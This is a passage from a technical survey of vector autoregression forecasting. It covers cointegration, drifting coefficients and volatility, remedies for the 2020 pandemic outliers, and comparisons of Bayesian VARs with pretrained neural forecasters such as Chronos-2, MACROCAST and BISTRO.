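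| 8 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Long run | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Consumption makes two thirds of the adjustment because its coefficient on the gap is twice as large. A VAR in changes omits the gap. Adding a few lagged changes recovers only part of the adjustment, because the gap depends on all past changes.

The same algebra works for any number of lags. With two lags, adding and subtracting A_2 y_(t-1) turns the VAR into

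Δy_t = c + Π y_(t-1) − A_2 Δy_(t-1) + u_t, where Π = A_1 + A_2 − I

With r long-run relations, Π equals αβ′, where α and β each have n rows and r columns. The columns of β define the gaps, and α contains the speeds of adjustment. In the example, β is (1, −1) and α is (−0.2, 0.1). If r is zero, Π is zero and a VAR in changes is correct. If r equals n, the levels are stationary.

### Estimating the relation

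Robert Engle and Clive Granger proposed a two-step method. The economist first regresses one series on the other in levels and saves the residuals, which estimate the gap. If a test shows that the residuals return to zero, the economist regresses the changes in each series on the lagged residual and on lagged changes. The test needs stricter critical values than an ordinary unit-root test, because the least-squares fit already makes the residuals look as stationary as possible. The method finds only one relation, and its results can depend on which series is on the left-hand side.

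Søren Johansen's method estimates the whole system by maximum likelihood and can find several relations. After removing the influence of lagged changes, it looks for the combinations of lagged levels that are most strongly correlated with the current changes. To test whether there are more than r relations, the economist computes

−T [ln(1 − ρ²_(r+1)) + ... + ln(1 − ρ²_n)]

where ρ²_1 to ρ²_n are the squared correlations, from largest to smallest. With 100 observations and squared correlations of 0.20 and 0.01, the statistic for r = 0 is 23.3. This exceeds the 5 per cent critical value of about 15.5, so there is at least one relation. For r = 1 it is 1.0, well below the critical value of 3.8, so the economist stops at one.

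### Whether the long-run relation improves forecasts

Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, showed that by the usual measures of accuracy, cointegration helps forecasts at short and moderate horizons, not at the long horizons where many economists had expected it to help most.

In their example, x is a random walk and y equals x plus temporary noise. The joint system uses the latest x to forecast both series. A separate model for y cannot isolate the noise in the latest y. The table shows the forecast error variance from separate models divided by that from the joint system, assuming that all disturbances have a variance of 1 and the coefficients are known.

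| Periods ahead | Both series, variances added together | Gap between the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1.62 |

The advantage in forecasting the individual series disappears at long horizons because correcting today's gap moves the distant forecasts by a fixed amount, while uncertainty about the shared trend keeps growing. The forecast of the gap remains better at every horizon. This matters to someone who needs consistent forecasts of, say, consumption and income, but it barely changes the average of the errors in each series.

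Christoffersen and Diebold point out that earlier simulations, which seemed to show large gains from imposing cointegration at long horizons, compared the cointegrated system with an unrestricted VAR in levels. That VAR forecasts badly because it underestimates persistence. In their own simulation, with 4,000 samples of 100 observations, a VAR in changes matched the cointegrated system at long horizons, though it forecast the gap between the series worse at every horizon. They also cite simulations of four series with two long-run relations, in which ignoring one relation did not harm forecasts at any horizon and ignoring both did not harm them at long horizons. When the number of long-run relations is uncertain, it is therefore safer to assume too few than too many.

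Forecasters can also treat a long-run relation as likely without imposing it. *Priors for the Long Run* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017) proposes a prior that pulls Π towards zero but, unlike the sum-of-coefficients prior, pulls less strongly on combinations of series that economic theory expects to be stationary. In the consumption example, it would shrink the coefficients on the gap much less than those on the sum of the two series.

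BVARs with the long-run prior gave better forecasts than more traditional BVARs, especially at long horizons. This is compatible with Christoffersen and Diebold's result, because the gain probably comes from correcting a different fault. Giannone and colleagues fitted a VAR with seven series and five lags to US data from 1955 to 1994. Without an informative prior, the fitted equations implied that most of the long rise and fall in interest rates was predictable in 1955. A Minnesota prior of conventional tightness gave similar results. The long-run prior makes such predictable paths less likely.

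### Coefficients and variances that drift

The relations between series can also change, for example when a central bank begins to react more strongly to inflation. The usual time-varying VAR lets every coefficient follow its own random walk:

a_t = a_(t-1) + η_t

Stochastic volatility does the same for the size of the innovations, using logs to keep the standard deviation σ_t positive:

ln σ_t = ln σ_(t-1) + ζ_t

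In 2005 Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent estimated a VAR in which both the coefficients and the variances drift. That same year, Giorgio Primiceri also let the same-period links between the innovations change.

A VAR with three series and two lags has 21 coefficients. If they drift, there are 4,200 over 200 quarters, so the model needs a strong prior to keep the steps in η_t small. The coefficients follow the noise if the prior is too weak and hardly move if it is too strong. Hardy and Korobilis (2025), in *Learning from crises*, note that Primiceri's preferred prior left the coefficients almost identical in three quite different periods, while separate regressions on parts of the sample suggest much larger shifts. Some of those shifts must be estimation error, however, because shorter samples give less precise estimates.

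Letting volatility change over time adds fewer unknowns than letting the coefficients change. It widens the forecast intervals in turbulent times and narrows them in calm ones. It also gives turbulent periods less weight in estimating the coefficients. If the standard deviation of the innovations doubles, each squared error counts a quarter as much.

### Sims's nine-variable model

*A Nine-Variable Probabilistic Macroeconomic Forecasting Model* (Sims, 1993) was an early paper to combine drifting coefficients with error variances that respond to the size of recent errors throughout the system. Sims had taken over Litterman's forecasting model in 1986, by which time it had grown from six series to nine. He also allowed for occasional large errors by drawing 31 per cent of all errors from a distribution 3.8 times as wide as the usual one.

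The prior kept the coefficients' drift slow. The coefficient on a series' own first lag had an initial prior standard deviation of about 0.2 and could move by about 0.02 in a typical quarter. Over 25 years, or 100 quarters, these steps would add as much uncertainty as there was at the start.

Sims compared this model with a simpler version that had constant coefficients and variances. Over 1949 to 1992, the new model's forecast errors for the GNP deflator were 13 per cent smaller one quarter ahead and 38 per cent smaller two years ahead. The gains were small for most other series, and two years ahead its errors were 10 per cent larger for real GNP and 20 per cent larger for investment. The new model also gave the observed data a much higher probability. The difference was equivalent to the simpler version having 30 per cent larger errors in every equation. The point forecasts had improved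 far less than that, so Sims concluded that much of the gain in probability came from describing the changing error variances better.

### Separating the two gains

Hardy and Korobilis tested how each change affects point forecasts. They fitted models with two lags to monthly US data from 1985 to 2023 on industrial production, consumer prices and the federal funds rate, and forecast the second half of the sample. The table gives RMSFE ratios relative to a constant VAR estimated by least squares, converted from the mean squared errors they reported. The first three models use a horseshoe prior, and the last uses Primiceri's.

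| Series | Months ahead | Constant | Changing volatility | Changing volatility and coefficients | The same, Primiceri's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Industrial production | 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Inflation | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
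| Inflation | 12 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Letting volatility change over time improves the short-range forecasts by a few per cent. Letting the coefficients drift as well improves the forecast of industrial production one month ahead, but in the other cases it makes no difference or makes the forecasts worse. Neither change improves forecasts a year ahead.

The gains are larger for forecast distributions, and they also come mainly from letting volatility change. In 2018 Joshua Chan and Eric Eisenstat compared such models on US data by their marginal likelihood, which measures the quality of one-step forecast distributions. A VAR with changing volatility and constant coefficients did better than one in which both changed. In *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility* (2022), Carriero, Clark and colleagues kept the coefficients constant in all their models of 16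 monthly US series. Even in the calm years from 1985 to 2007, letting volatility change roughly quadrupled the probability density that the forecasts gave to the actual outcomes in a typical month.

### What the pandemic did to least squares

In April 2020 the US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points, about 100 times its typical monthly change. Because least squares minimizes squared errors, one month like that can affect the estimates more than decades of normal data.

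Suppose a single series has a mean of zero, a true coefficient of 0.5 on its own lag and innovations with a variance of 1. Over 400 ordinary months, the squared lags add up to about 533 and the products of each value with its lag to about 267, so the estimated coefficient is 267/533, or about 0.5. If the series then falls to −50 and rebounds to 20 the next month, the rebound adds 2,500 to the sum of squares and −1,000 to the sum of products. The estimate becomes −733/3,033, or about −0.24.

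The distortion in the estimate comes from the 45-point surprise that followed the lagged value of −50, not from the extreme value itself. If −50 had led to −25, as the true coefficient predicts, it would have made the estimate more precise. Dividing both sides of that month's equation by 45 reduces its contributions to 1.2 and −0.5 and returns the estimate to 0.50.

### Scaling the extreme months

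Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, apply this correction to a whole VAR by multiplying the innovations by a factor s_t:

y_t = c + A_1 y_(t-1) + ... + A_p y_(t-p) + s_t u_t

The factor s_t is 1 until February 2020 and takes separate values in March, April and May. After that, the part above 1 shrinks by a constant percentage each month. Given the factors, the forecaster divides the data by s_t and estimates the VAR as usual. The best factors are those that make the observed data most probable, allowing for the prior.

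Using monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices, they estimated factors of about 17, 70 and 20. April 2020, with a factor of 70, therefore had 1/4,900 of an ordinary month's weight. When they treated the three months as normal data, the impulse responses exploded. The preferred Minnesota prior also became much looser, because only large changes in the coefficients could fit the new observations.

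Leaving the three months out gave almost the same impulse responses as scaling them, but it made the forecast intervals too narrow because it implied that shocks had returned to their usual size at once. With a scaling factor of 20 in May and the central assumption of a 20 per cent monthly decline, shocks would still be five times their usual size in December. That assumption could not yet be tested with the data available in mid-2020. The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says more cautiously that ignoring the months "may" understate uncertainty.

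Dropping the crisis months can still be good enough for point forecasts. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, excluded those months when estimating a VAR that combines monthly and quarterly series. The model's forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020 but later were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters.

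### Outliers at unknown dates

Lenza and Primiceri's method requires knowing when the extreme months occurred, and it scales every series by the same factor. Ordinary stochastic volatility doesn't require those dates, but it treats every increase in volatility as lasting. When Carriero and colleagues applied it to annualized payroll growth, the estimated standard deviation of the innovations rose from below 10 percentage points to nearly 60 in April 2020, and the model projected that level into the future.

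They therefore multiplied each series' slowly changing volatility by a temporary outlier factor, which equals 1 in most months but occasionally jumps to between 2 and 20. A second version adds smaller, more frequent jumps. With both kinds of jump, the estimated volatility of payroll growth reached about 90 in April, but its lasting part never rose much above 12.

The table gives the total log density that each method assigned to the actual outcomes one month ahead, minus the total for ordinary stochastic volatility. A positive number means the method did better than ordinary stochastic volatility.

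| Period | Rare large outliers | Large and small outliers | Extreme values treated as missing | Constant variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2007 | −10 | −42 | −7 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | 30 | 22 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | 233 | 225 | −740 | −8,167 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 | −1 | 3 | −66 | −618 |

Nearly all the gain during the pandemic came in the first four months. In calm years the outlier factors made forecasts slightly worse. Treating extreme values as missing did badly because it made no allowance for further extremes. Despite the slight loss in calm years, Carriero and colleagues prefer the version with both kinds of outlier for forecasting. Between 1975 and 2017, its point forecasts were about as accurate as those from ordinary stochastic volatility, but its forecast distributions two years ahead were better for most series, by up to 15 per cent.

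None of this protects a forecast from an extreme starting value. Even with the correct coefficient of 0.5, a series at −50 has a forecast of −25. With data up to April 2020, the constant-variance VAR predicted that payrolls would fall by about another 11 per cent in May. The VAR with ordinary stochastic volatility and the version with both kinds of outlier each predicted a fall of less than 2 per cent, but payrolls rose.

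### Coefficients tied to observed indicators

Random-walk coefficients adapt slowly, so they may still be adjusting when a crisis is over. Hardy and Korobilis replace the random steps with observed indicators:

a_t = a + γ C_t

where C_t is the running sum of past values of indicators such as financial stress, uncertainty and consumer sentiment, and γ contains the effect of each indicator on each coefficient. A bad month for financial stress shifts the coefficients at once, and they stay there until later readings offset it. The model becomes an ordinary regression in which the lags also appear multiplied by these sums. With 12 indicators, each equation of the US model has 91 coefficients instead of seven, and a horseshoe prior shrinks most of them towards zero.

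For US inflation, this model had the lowest errors of all those tested at horizons of two to 18 months. Its RMSFE ratio three months ahead was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a model with changing volatility alone. For industrial production it was best from three to nine months ahead, by smaller margins. In the euro area it forecast GDP growth about as well as a model with random-walk coefficients. Constant-coefficient models often predicted the risk of unusually low outcomes better.

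The indicators may have helped only by adding information. To check this, Hardy and Korobilis also put a single factor extracted from them into a constant VAR, which was more accurate one month ahead but usually less accurate after that. This supports their explanation, although one factor cannot capture all the information in 12 indicators. More seriously, they chose indicators known to have signalled past breaks, and the test period includes 2008 and 2020, so a forecaster in 2004 might have chosen different ones.

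### Common volatility in a large panel

With many series, estimating an independent volatility for each one is demanding, and uncertainty tends to rise in many of them together. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, model 20 quarterly US series using three common factors with changing volatility, and also give each series its own volatility. They let a series' own volatility affect its expected value. Higher volatility was associated with lower growth in several series, including output, consumption and employment.

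Most versions did worse than a standard VAR with stochastic volatility when the 2008 crisis began, but within a few quarters they were forecasting interest rates, spreads and prices better. During the pandemic, their forecasts one quarter ahead were usually better for the eight series examined most closely, but their point forecasts of producer prices a year ahead were worse. Letting volatility affect expected values improved forecasts only modestly before the pandemic, and the gains were somewhat clearer during it for the forecast distributions of some interest rates. Each crisis provides only eight quarters of forecasts, so the ranking of these versions could easily change in the next crisis.

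## How VAR forecasts compare with simpler models and with pretrained forecasters

Until recently, forecasters had to estimate every model on the series they wanted to forecast. A pretrained forecaster is a neural network that its developers train once on a large collection of series from many fields. A user can then give it the history of a new series and get forecasts without estimating anything. Comparing such a network with a VAR takes more care than comparing two VARs.

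### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives each model only the data that forecasters had at the time. Statistical agencies keep revising GDP growth after its first release, and the average revision is more than one percentage point at an annual rate. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps monthly snapshots of the data, called vintages, so a tester can give each model the vintage from the forecast date.

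A comparison should also use the same series, forecast dates and benchmark for every model. Bańbura and colleagues divided their large BVAR's errors by those of a random walk, so their ratios are not comparable with ratios that use an autoregression as the benchmark.

Re-estimating a VAR at each forecast date keeps later data out of its coefficients. A pretrained forecaster has fixed coefficients, and its training data may already contain the values it is supposed to predict. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, call this temporal contamination. They also describe revision bias, which comes from training a network on revised figures that were not available at the time. The training data listed for Moirai, a pretrained forecaster from the software company Salesforce, includes many standard US economic series, so temporal contamination is a real risk.

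One solution is to test a model only on data published after its release. For a model released in late 2025, that leaves about a year of monthly figures, too few to judge forecasts a year ahead. The alternative is to train a model only on data up to the forecast date.

### Pretrained forecasters that learn from simulated VARs

Chronos-2, developed at Amazon, is a 120-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It alternates between combining information across dates within each series and across series at the same date. It outputs quantiles, which give a range as well as a central forecast. Because collections of real data consist mostly of single series, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026, *Chronos-2*) generated all the multivariate training examples artificially, some of them from VARs with randomly chosen links between the series.

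Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST, a much smaller network with one million parameters, to avoid both kinds of leakage. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and outliers. For each vintage, they then trained it further on panels simulated from econometric models, which they estimated on the data available that month, and on panels made by joining blocks of the actual data in random order. Of the 2,100 panels, 500 came from BVARs, 400 from univariate autoregressions, 300 from factor models and 900 from the joined blocks. Updating the model for a new vintage takes less than 45 minutes.

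MACROCAST therefore depends partly on BVARs, although we cannot tell from the published results how much the BVAR panels contribute to its accuracy.

### A real-time test on 123 US series

Carriero and colleagues forecast 123 monthly US series from each vintage between August 1999 and December 2024. They measured errors against the figures available about six months after the forecast month, and left out forecasts for January to June 2020. The benchmark was a first-order autoregression, re-estimated on each vintage. The BVAR used all the available series, six lags and a conjugate prior, with additional priors on sums of coefficients and starting values. Its tightness settings came from the marginal likelihood. They used Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small, a recent version of Moirai, as released.

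The table gives each model's RMSFE divided by the autoregression's, for the median series. Zero months ahead means the month of the vintage, for which no figures had yet come out.

| Model | 0 months | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
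| Moirai2-Small | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

The BVAR beats the autoregression for 53 per cent of the series one month ahead, but for only 17 per cent twelve months ahead. MACROCAST beats the autoregression for about 86 per cent of the series at one month and about 75 per cent at twelve. It also rarely does much worse than the autoregression, whereas the BVAR and the factor model have errors more than 10 per cent larger than the autoregression's for about a quarter of the series at twelve months.

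The differences are small, however. For the median series, MACROCAST's error was 2.9 per cent lower than the autoregression's at one month and 0.5 per cent lower at twelve. At one month, it was the only model whose improvement was significant at the 10 per cent level for more than half the series.

A stronger BVAR might have done better. This one assumed constant variances, and its later estimation samples apparently included the extreme months of 2020 without any of the remedies developed for them. It also used the same few tightness settings to forecast every series in the panel.

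### Where the BVAR did well and badly

The medians hide large differences between series. These are the RMSFE ratios for four closely watched ones:

| Series | Months ahead | BVAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Employment | 12 | 1.042 | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| Unemployment rate | 12 | 1.046 | 0.991 | 1.001 |
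| Industrial production | 1 | 0.962 | 1.011 | 0.987 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 1.040 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 | 1.557 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| Federal funds rate | 12 | 1.126 | 1.009 | 0.989 |

One month ahead, the BVAR forecasts unemployment about as well as Chronos-2 and much better than MACROCAST, and it is the best of the three for industrial production. Other series contain useful early information about the labour market that a large linear model can use, but the BVAR's advantage is gone by the time the forecast horizon reaches a year.

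The BVAR's worst result is for the federal funds rate, where its error one month ahead is 56 per cent larger than the autoregression's. Carriero and colleagues link this to how they transformed the data. They made every series stationary, as is usual for this database, which meant forecasting the interest rate's monthly change. Earlier large BVARs did better with rates in levels. The priors on sums of coefficients and on starting values also suit levels better than changes.

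The transformation cannot be the whole explanation, because the autoregression used the same monthly changes. The factor model did just as badly, with a ratio of 1.576. The federal funds rate hardly moved from near zero for much of the test period, so any change that a model inferred from other series was usually wrong. This probably hurt the two models with many predictors most. The test shows that a large BVAR in changes forecasts interest rates poorly, but it does not show how a BVAR in levels would have done.

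For housing, Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small forecast best, and their lead grows with the horizon. Across the ten series on housing starts and permits, Chronos-2's median ratio falls from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at twelve, and Moirai2-Small's falls from 0.912 to 0.792. At twelve months, MACROCAST's ratio is 0.921 and the BVAR's is 1.034. Carriero and colleagues suggest that part of this lead may come from the two larger networks' broader training data, which could include the outcomes being forecast. But such leakage is unlikely to explain most of Chronos-2's performance on other series, since MACROCAST has no leakage and does about as well on them.

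The gains also depend on the period. MACROCAST improved on the autoregression most clearly around the 2001 recession and the financial crisis of 2008–09. In the calm years before and after the crisis, the autoregression was hard to beat. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steadily in 2022 and 2023, the autoregression predicted the federal funds rate much better than MACROCAST.

### Chronos-2 against BVARs in crises

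Pablo Guerron-Quintana, S. Kumar and Z. Liang compared Chronos-2 with BVARs in a working paper of May 2026, using small, medium and large sets of series from the same US database. According to Carriero and colleagues' summary, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was greatest in crises, when the relations a linear model relies on no longer hold.

The result is plausible, since MACROCAST also did best in crises, but leakage may have contributed to it. The test did not rule out both kinds of leakage, and a network trained on data that include 2008 or 2020 has an advantage in forecasting those years. Guerron-Quintana is also one of the developers of Chronos-2.

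The same study tested fine-tuning, which means training the network further on the data of interest. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample made its forecasts worse for most series and horizons. The explanation offered is that the network overfitted, adjusting to the peculiarities of the sample and losing some of what it had learned from its original, more varied training data. Estimating too many VAR coefficients from too few observations also causes overfitting.

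Hybrids of econometric and pretrained models look more promising. In an earlier study, revised in 2025, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar compared several pretrained forecasters with traditional models. They found that hybrids consistently outperformed either type alone, while fine-tuning the large networks directly on economic series added little. These results led them to train MACROCAST on simulated data.

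Chib and Tan (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, do something similar with a theoretical model of the economy instead of BVARs. They estimate the model on the first part of the data, simulate millions of artificial panels from it and train a transformer on them. Del Negro and Schorfheide similarly added simulated observations to a VAR's data as a prior.

### BISTRO and the inflation of 2021

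The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, fine-tuned Moirai on its own large collection of macroeconomic data. *BISTRO* (2026) describes the resulting model and compares its forecasts of the 2021 rise in US inflation with those of Moirai and a first-order autoregression. In March 2021 all three predicted that inflation would settle near 2 per cent. By June, BISTRO was forecasting more persistent inflation, while the other two models were forecasting a decline. In December, BISTRO predicted that inflation would rise further and stay high, which was close to what happened.

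However, BISTRO's training data included this period. The article responds that nobody had labelled the series as inflation, that the training data contained monthly rather than annual rates, and that a model that had memorized the series would have predicted the surge perfectly. This rules out exact memorization, but the network could still have learned the general shape of the episode.

A second test used data for 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24, which the BIS had kept out of the training sample. For the United States, BISTRO beat the autoregression at three, six and twelve months but not at one. For other advanced economies the results were mixed, partly because of large errors for the United Kingdom and New Zealand in 2023–24. This is better evidence than the first test, but BISTRO's training sample runs to 2022, so it includes the years after each of the first three test periods. The autoregression's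 coefficients also stayed fixed throughout each test. The comparison did not include a VAR, so it cannot show whether BISTRO would replace one.

### Do the other series help?

Using several series together can help a pretrained forecaster too. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on German consumer prices for 2021 to 2025, divided into 110 product groups. When it forecast each group separately, it was about as accurate as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, a method that projects a weighted average of past values. When it forecast related groups together, such as all kinds of food, it beat both methods for most groups at 3 and 12 months ahead. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that Chronos-2 predicted share prices and US Treasury rates better from several related series than from one. Neither result compares Chronos-2 with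 a VAR, but both support the VAR's premise that the past of one series can improve forecasts of another.

### Attention as a VAR with changing weights

Transformers and VARs have more in common than their origins suggest. A transformer's central operation, called attention, gives each past date a score that depends on how its values relate to the latest ones. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and then takes a weighted average of the past. Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez (2026), in *Attention-Based Vector Autoregressions*, show that in the simplest case this is a VAR whose coefficients on lag l at date t are

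A_(t,l) = α_(t,l) B

where B is a fixed n × n matrix and α_(t,l) is the attention weight on that lag. In a time-varying VAR of the usual kind, the coefficients drift at random. Here they are a fixed function of the recent data.

In one of their examples, a single series has two lags, and the weight on the first is

1 / [1 + exp(δ − β y_(t-1) (y_(t-1) − y_(t-2)))]

with the rest on the second. Take B = 0.9, β = 0.5 and δ = −1, which are invented values. If the series has stood at 1 for two periods, the first lag has a weight of 0.73 and the next forecast is 0.90. Had the latest value been 2, the weight would have been 0.88 and the forecast 1.69, an increase of 0.79. Had it been 0, the weight would again have been 0.73 and the forecast 0.24, a decrease of 0.66.

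An upward surprise of one point therefore has a larger effect than a downward surprise of the same size. Unlike a linear VAR, an attention-based VAR lets impulse responses depend on the recent past and on the size and sign of the surprise. Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez suggest using it to study whether the effects of government spending depend on the state of the economy, but their results are about forecasting.

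A single set of attention weights is too restrictive for many ordinary VARs, because the weights are all positive and every lag shares the same matrix B. For example, it cannot reproduce

y_t = 1.70 y_(t-1) − 0.7225 y_(t-2) + ε_t

whose response to a unit shock rises to 2.66 after five periods before it fades. Two sets of weights, each with its own B, are enough. One puts 0.8 on the first lag and 0.2 on the second, with B = 2.5075. The other reverses the weights, with B = −1.53. Adding them gives 0.8 × 2.5075 − 0.2 × 1.53 = 1.70 on the first lag and −0.7225 on the second. With as many sets of weights as lags, attention can represent any VAR with constant coefficients.

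Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez use a prior centred on a constant VAR, with weights that decline at longer lags as in the Minnesota prior. They tested many versions with 12 lags on seven quarterly US series, forecasting GDP one to eight quarters ahead from 2010 to early 2026. The versions that beat a standard Bayesian VAR limited the number of common movements and sets of weights, and let volatility change.

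Once the model allowed volatility to change, forecasts were better when the prior kept the lag weights nearly constant. This agrees with Hardy and Korobilis's finding that allowing volatility to change usually helps more than allowing coefficients to drift. It also suggests that attention's most distinctive feature, weights that respond to the data, adds little to forecasts from a small macroeconomic system.

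For 15 series, the method drew 5,000 sets of parameters in 2.9 minutes, while the usual time-varying VAR took about 12 days and a constant BVAR took 4 seconds.

### What central banks still use VARs for

Central banks use BVARs to check other forecasts as well as to make their own. In 2019, Elena Angelini and colleagues at the European Central Bank built one for the four largest euro area economies. They proposed it as a benchmark for judging whether the Eurosystem's projections, which include expert judgement, are consistent with their assumptions about financial markets, the world economy and fiscal policy. In 2021, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors published a BVAR of 31 US series, which they used to assess the economic outlook and build scenarios.

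Pretrained forecasters can also produce scenarios, but these can be misleading. The BIS gave BISTRO several future paths for the oil price. Inflation responded more to a 3 per cent rise than to a 3 per cent fall, and a 9 per cent rise had more than three times the effect of a 3 per cent rise. A linear VAR would miss both patterns. But BISTRO also reproduces the price puzzle, predicting higher inflation when the path specifies a higher policy rate. *BISTRO* explains that the model captures only historical correlations and cannot identify economic shocks.

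An economist with a VAR can handle this by adding identifying assumptions. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* develops scenarios in which the user specifies which shocks drive the assumed path. The inflation forecast after a rise in oil prices can then depend on whether a supply disruption or strong world demand caused the rise. The assumptions may be wrong, but they are explicit, so another economist can replace them and compare the results.

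Other models can also be used for such analysis. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) constructs scenarios and generalized impulse responses with regression trees, which allow for nonlinear effects, and Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang extend structural identification to pretrained models. But these methods are newer, and Chen and Wang caution that the established tools for testing hypotheses and analysing shocks do not apply directly to many modern forecasting models. With a VAR, an analyst can trace a forecast back to particular lags and compute an impulse response and its uncertainty band from the same estimates.

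VARs also take little computing time, though this no longer sets them apart. Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez timed a BVAR with 199 series and 12 lags at 2.3 minutes. Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor and can also run on an ordinary computer. VARs are still easier to rebuild, because anyone with the data can re-estimate one for a different country, period or set of series, whereas few users of a large pretrained forecaster could retrain it from scratch.
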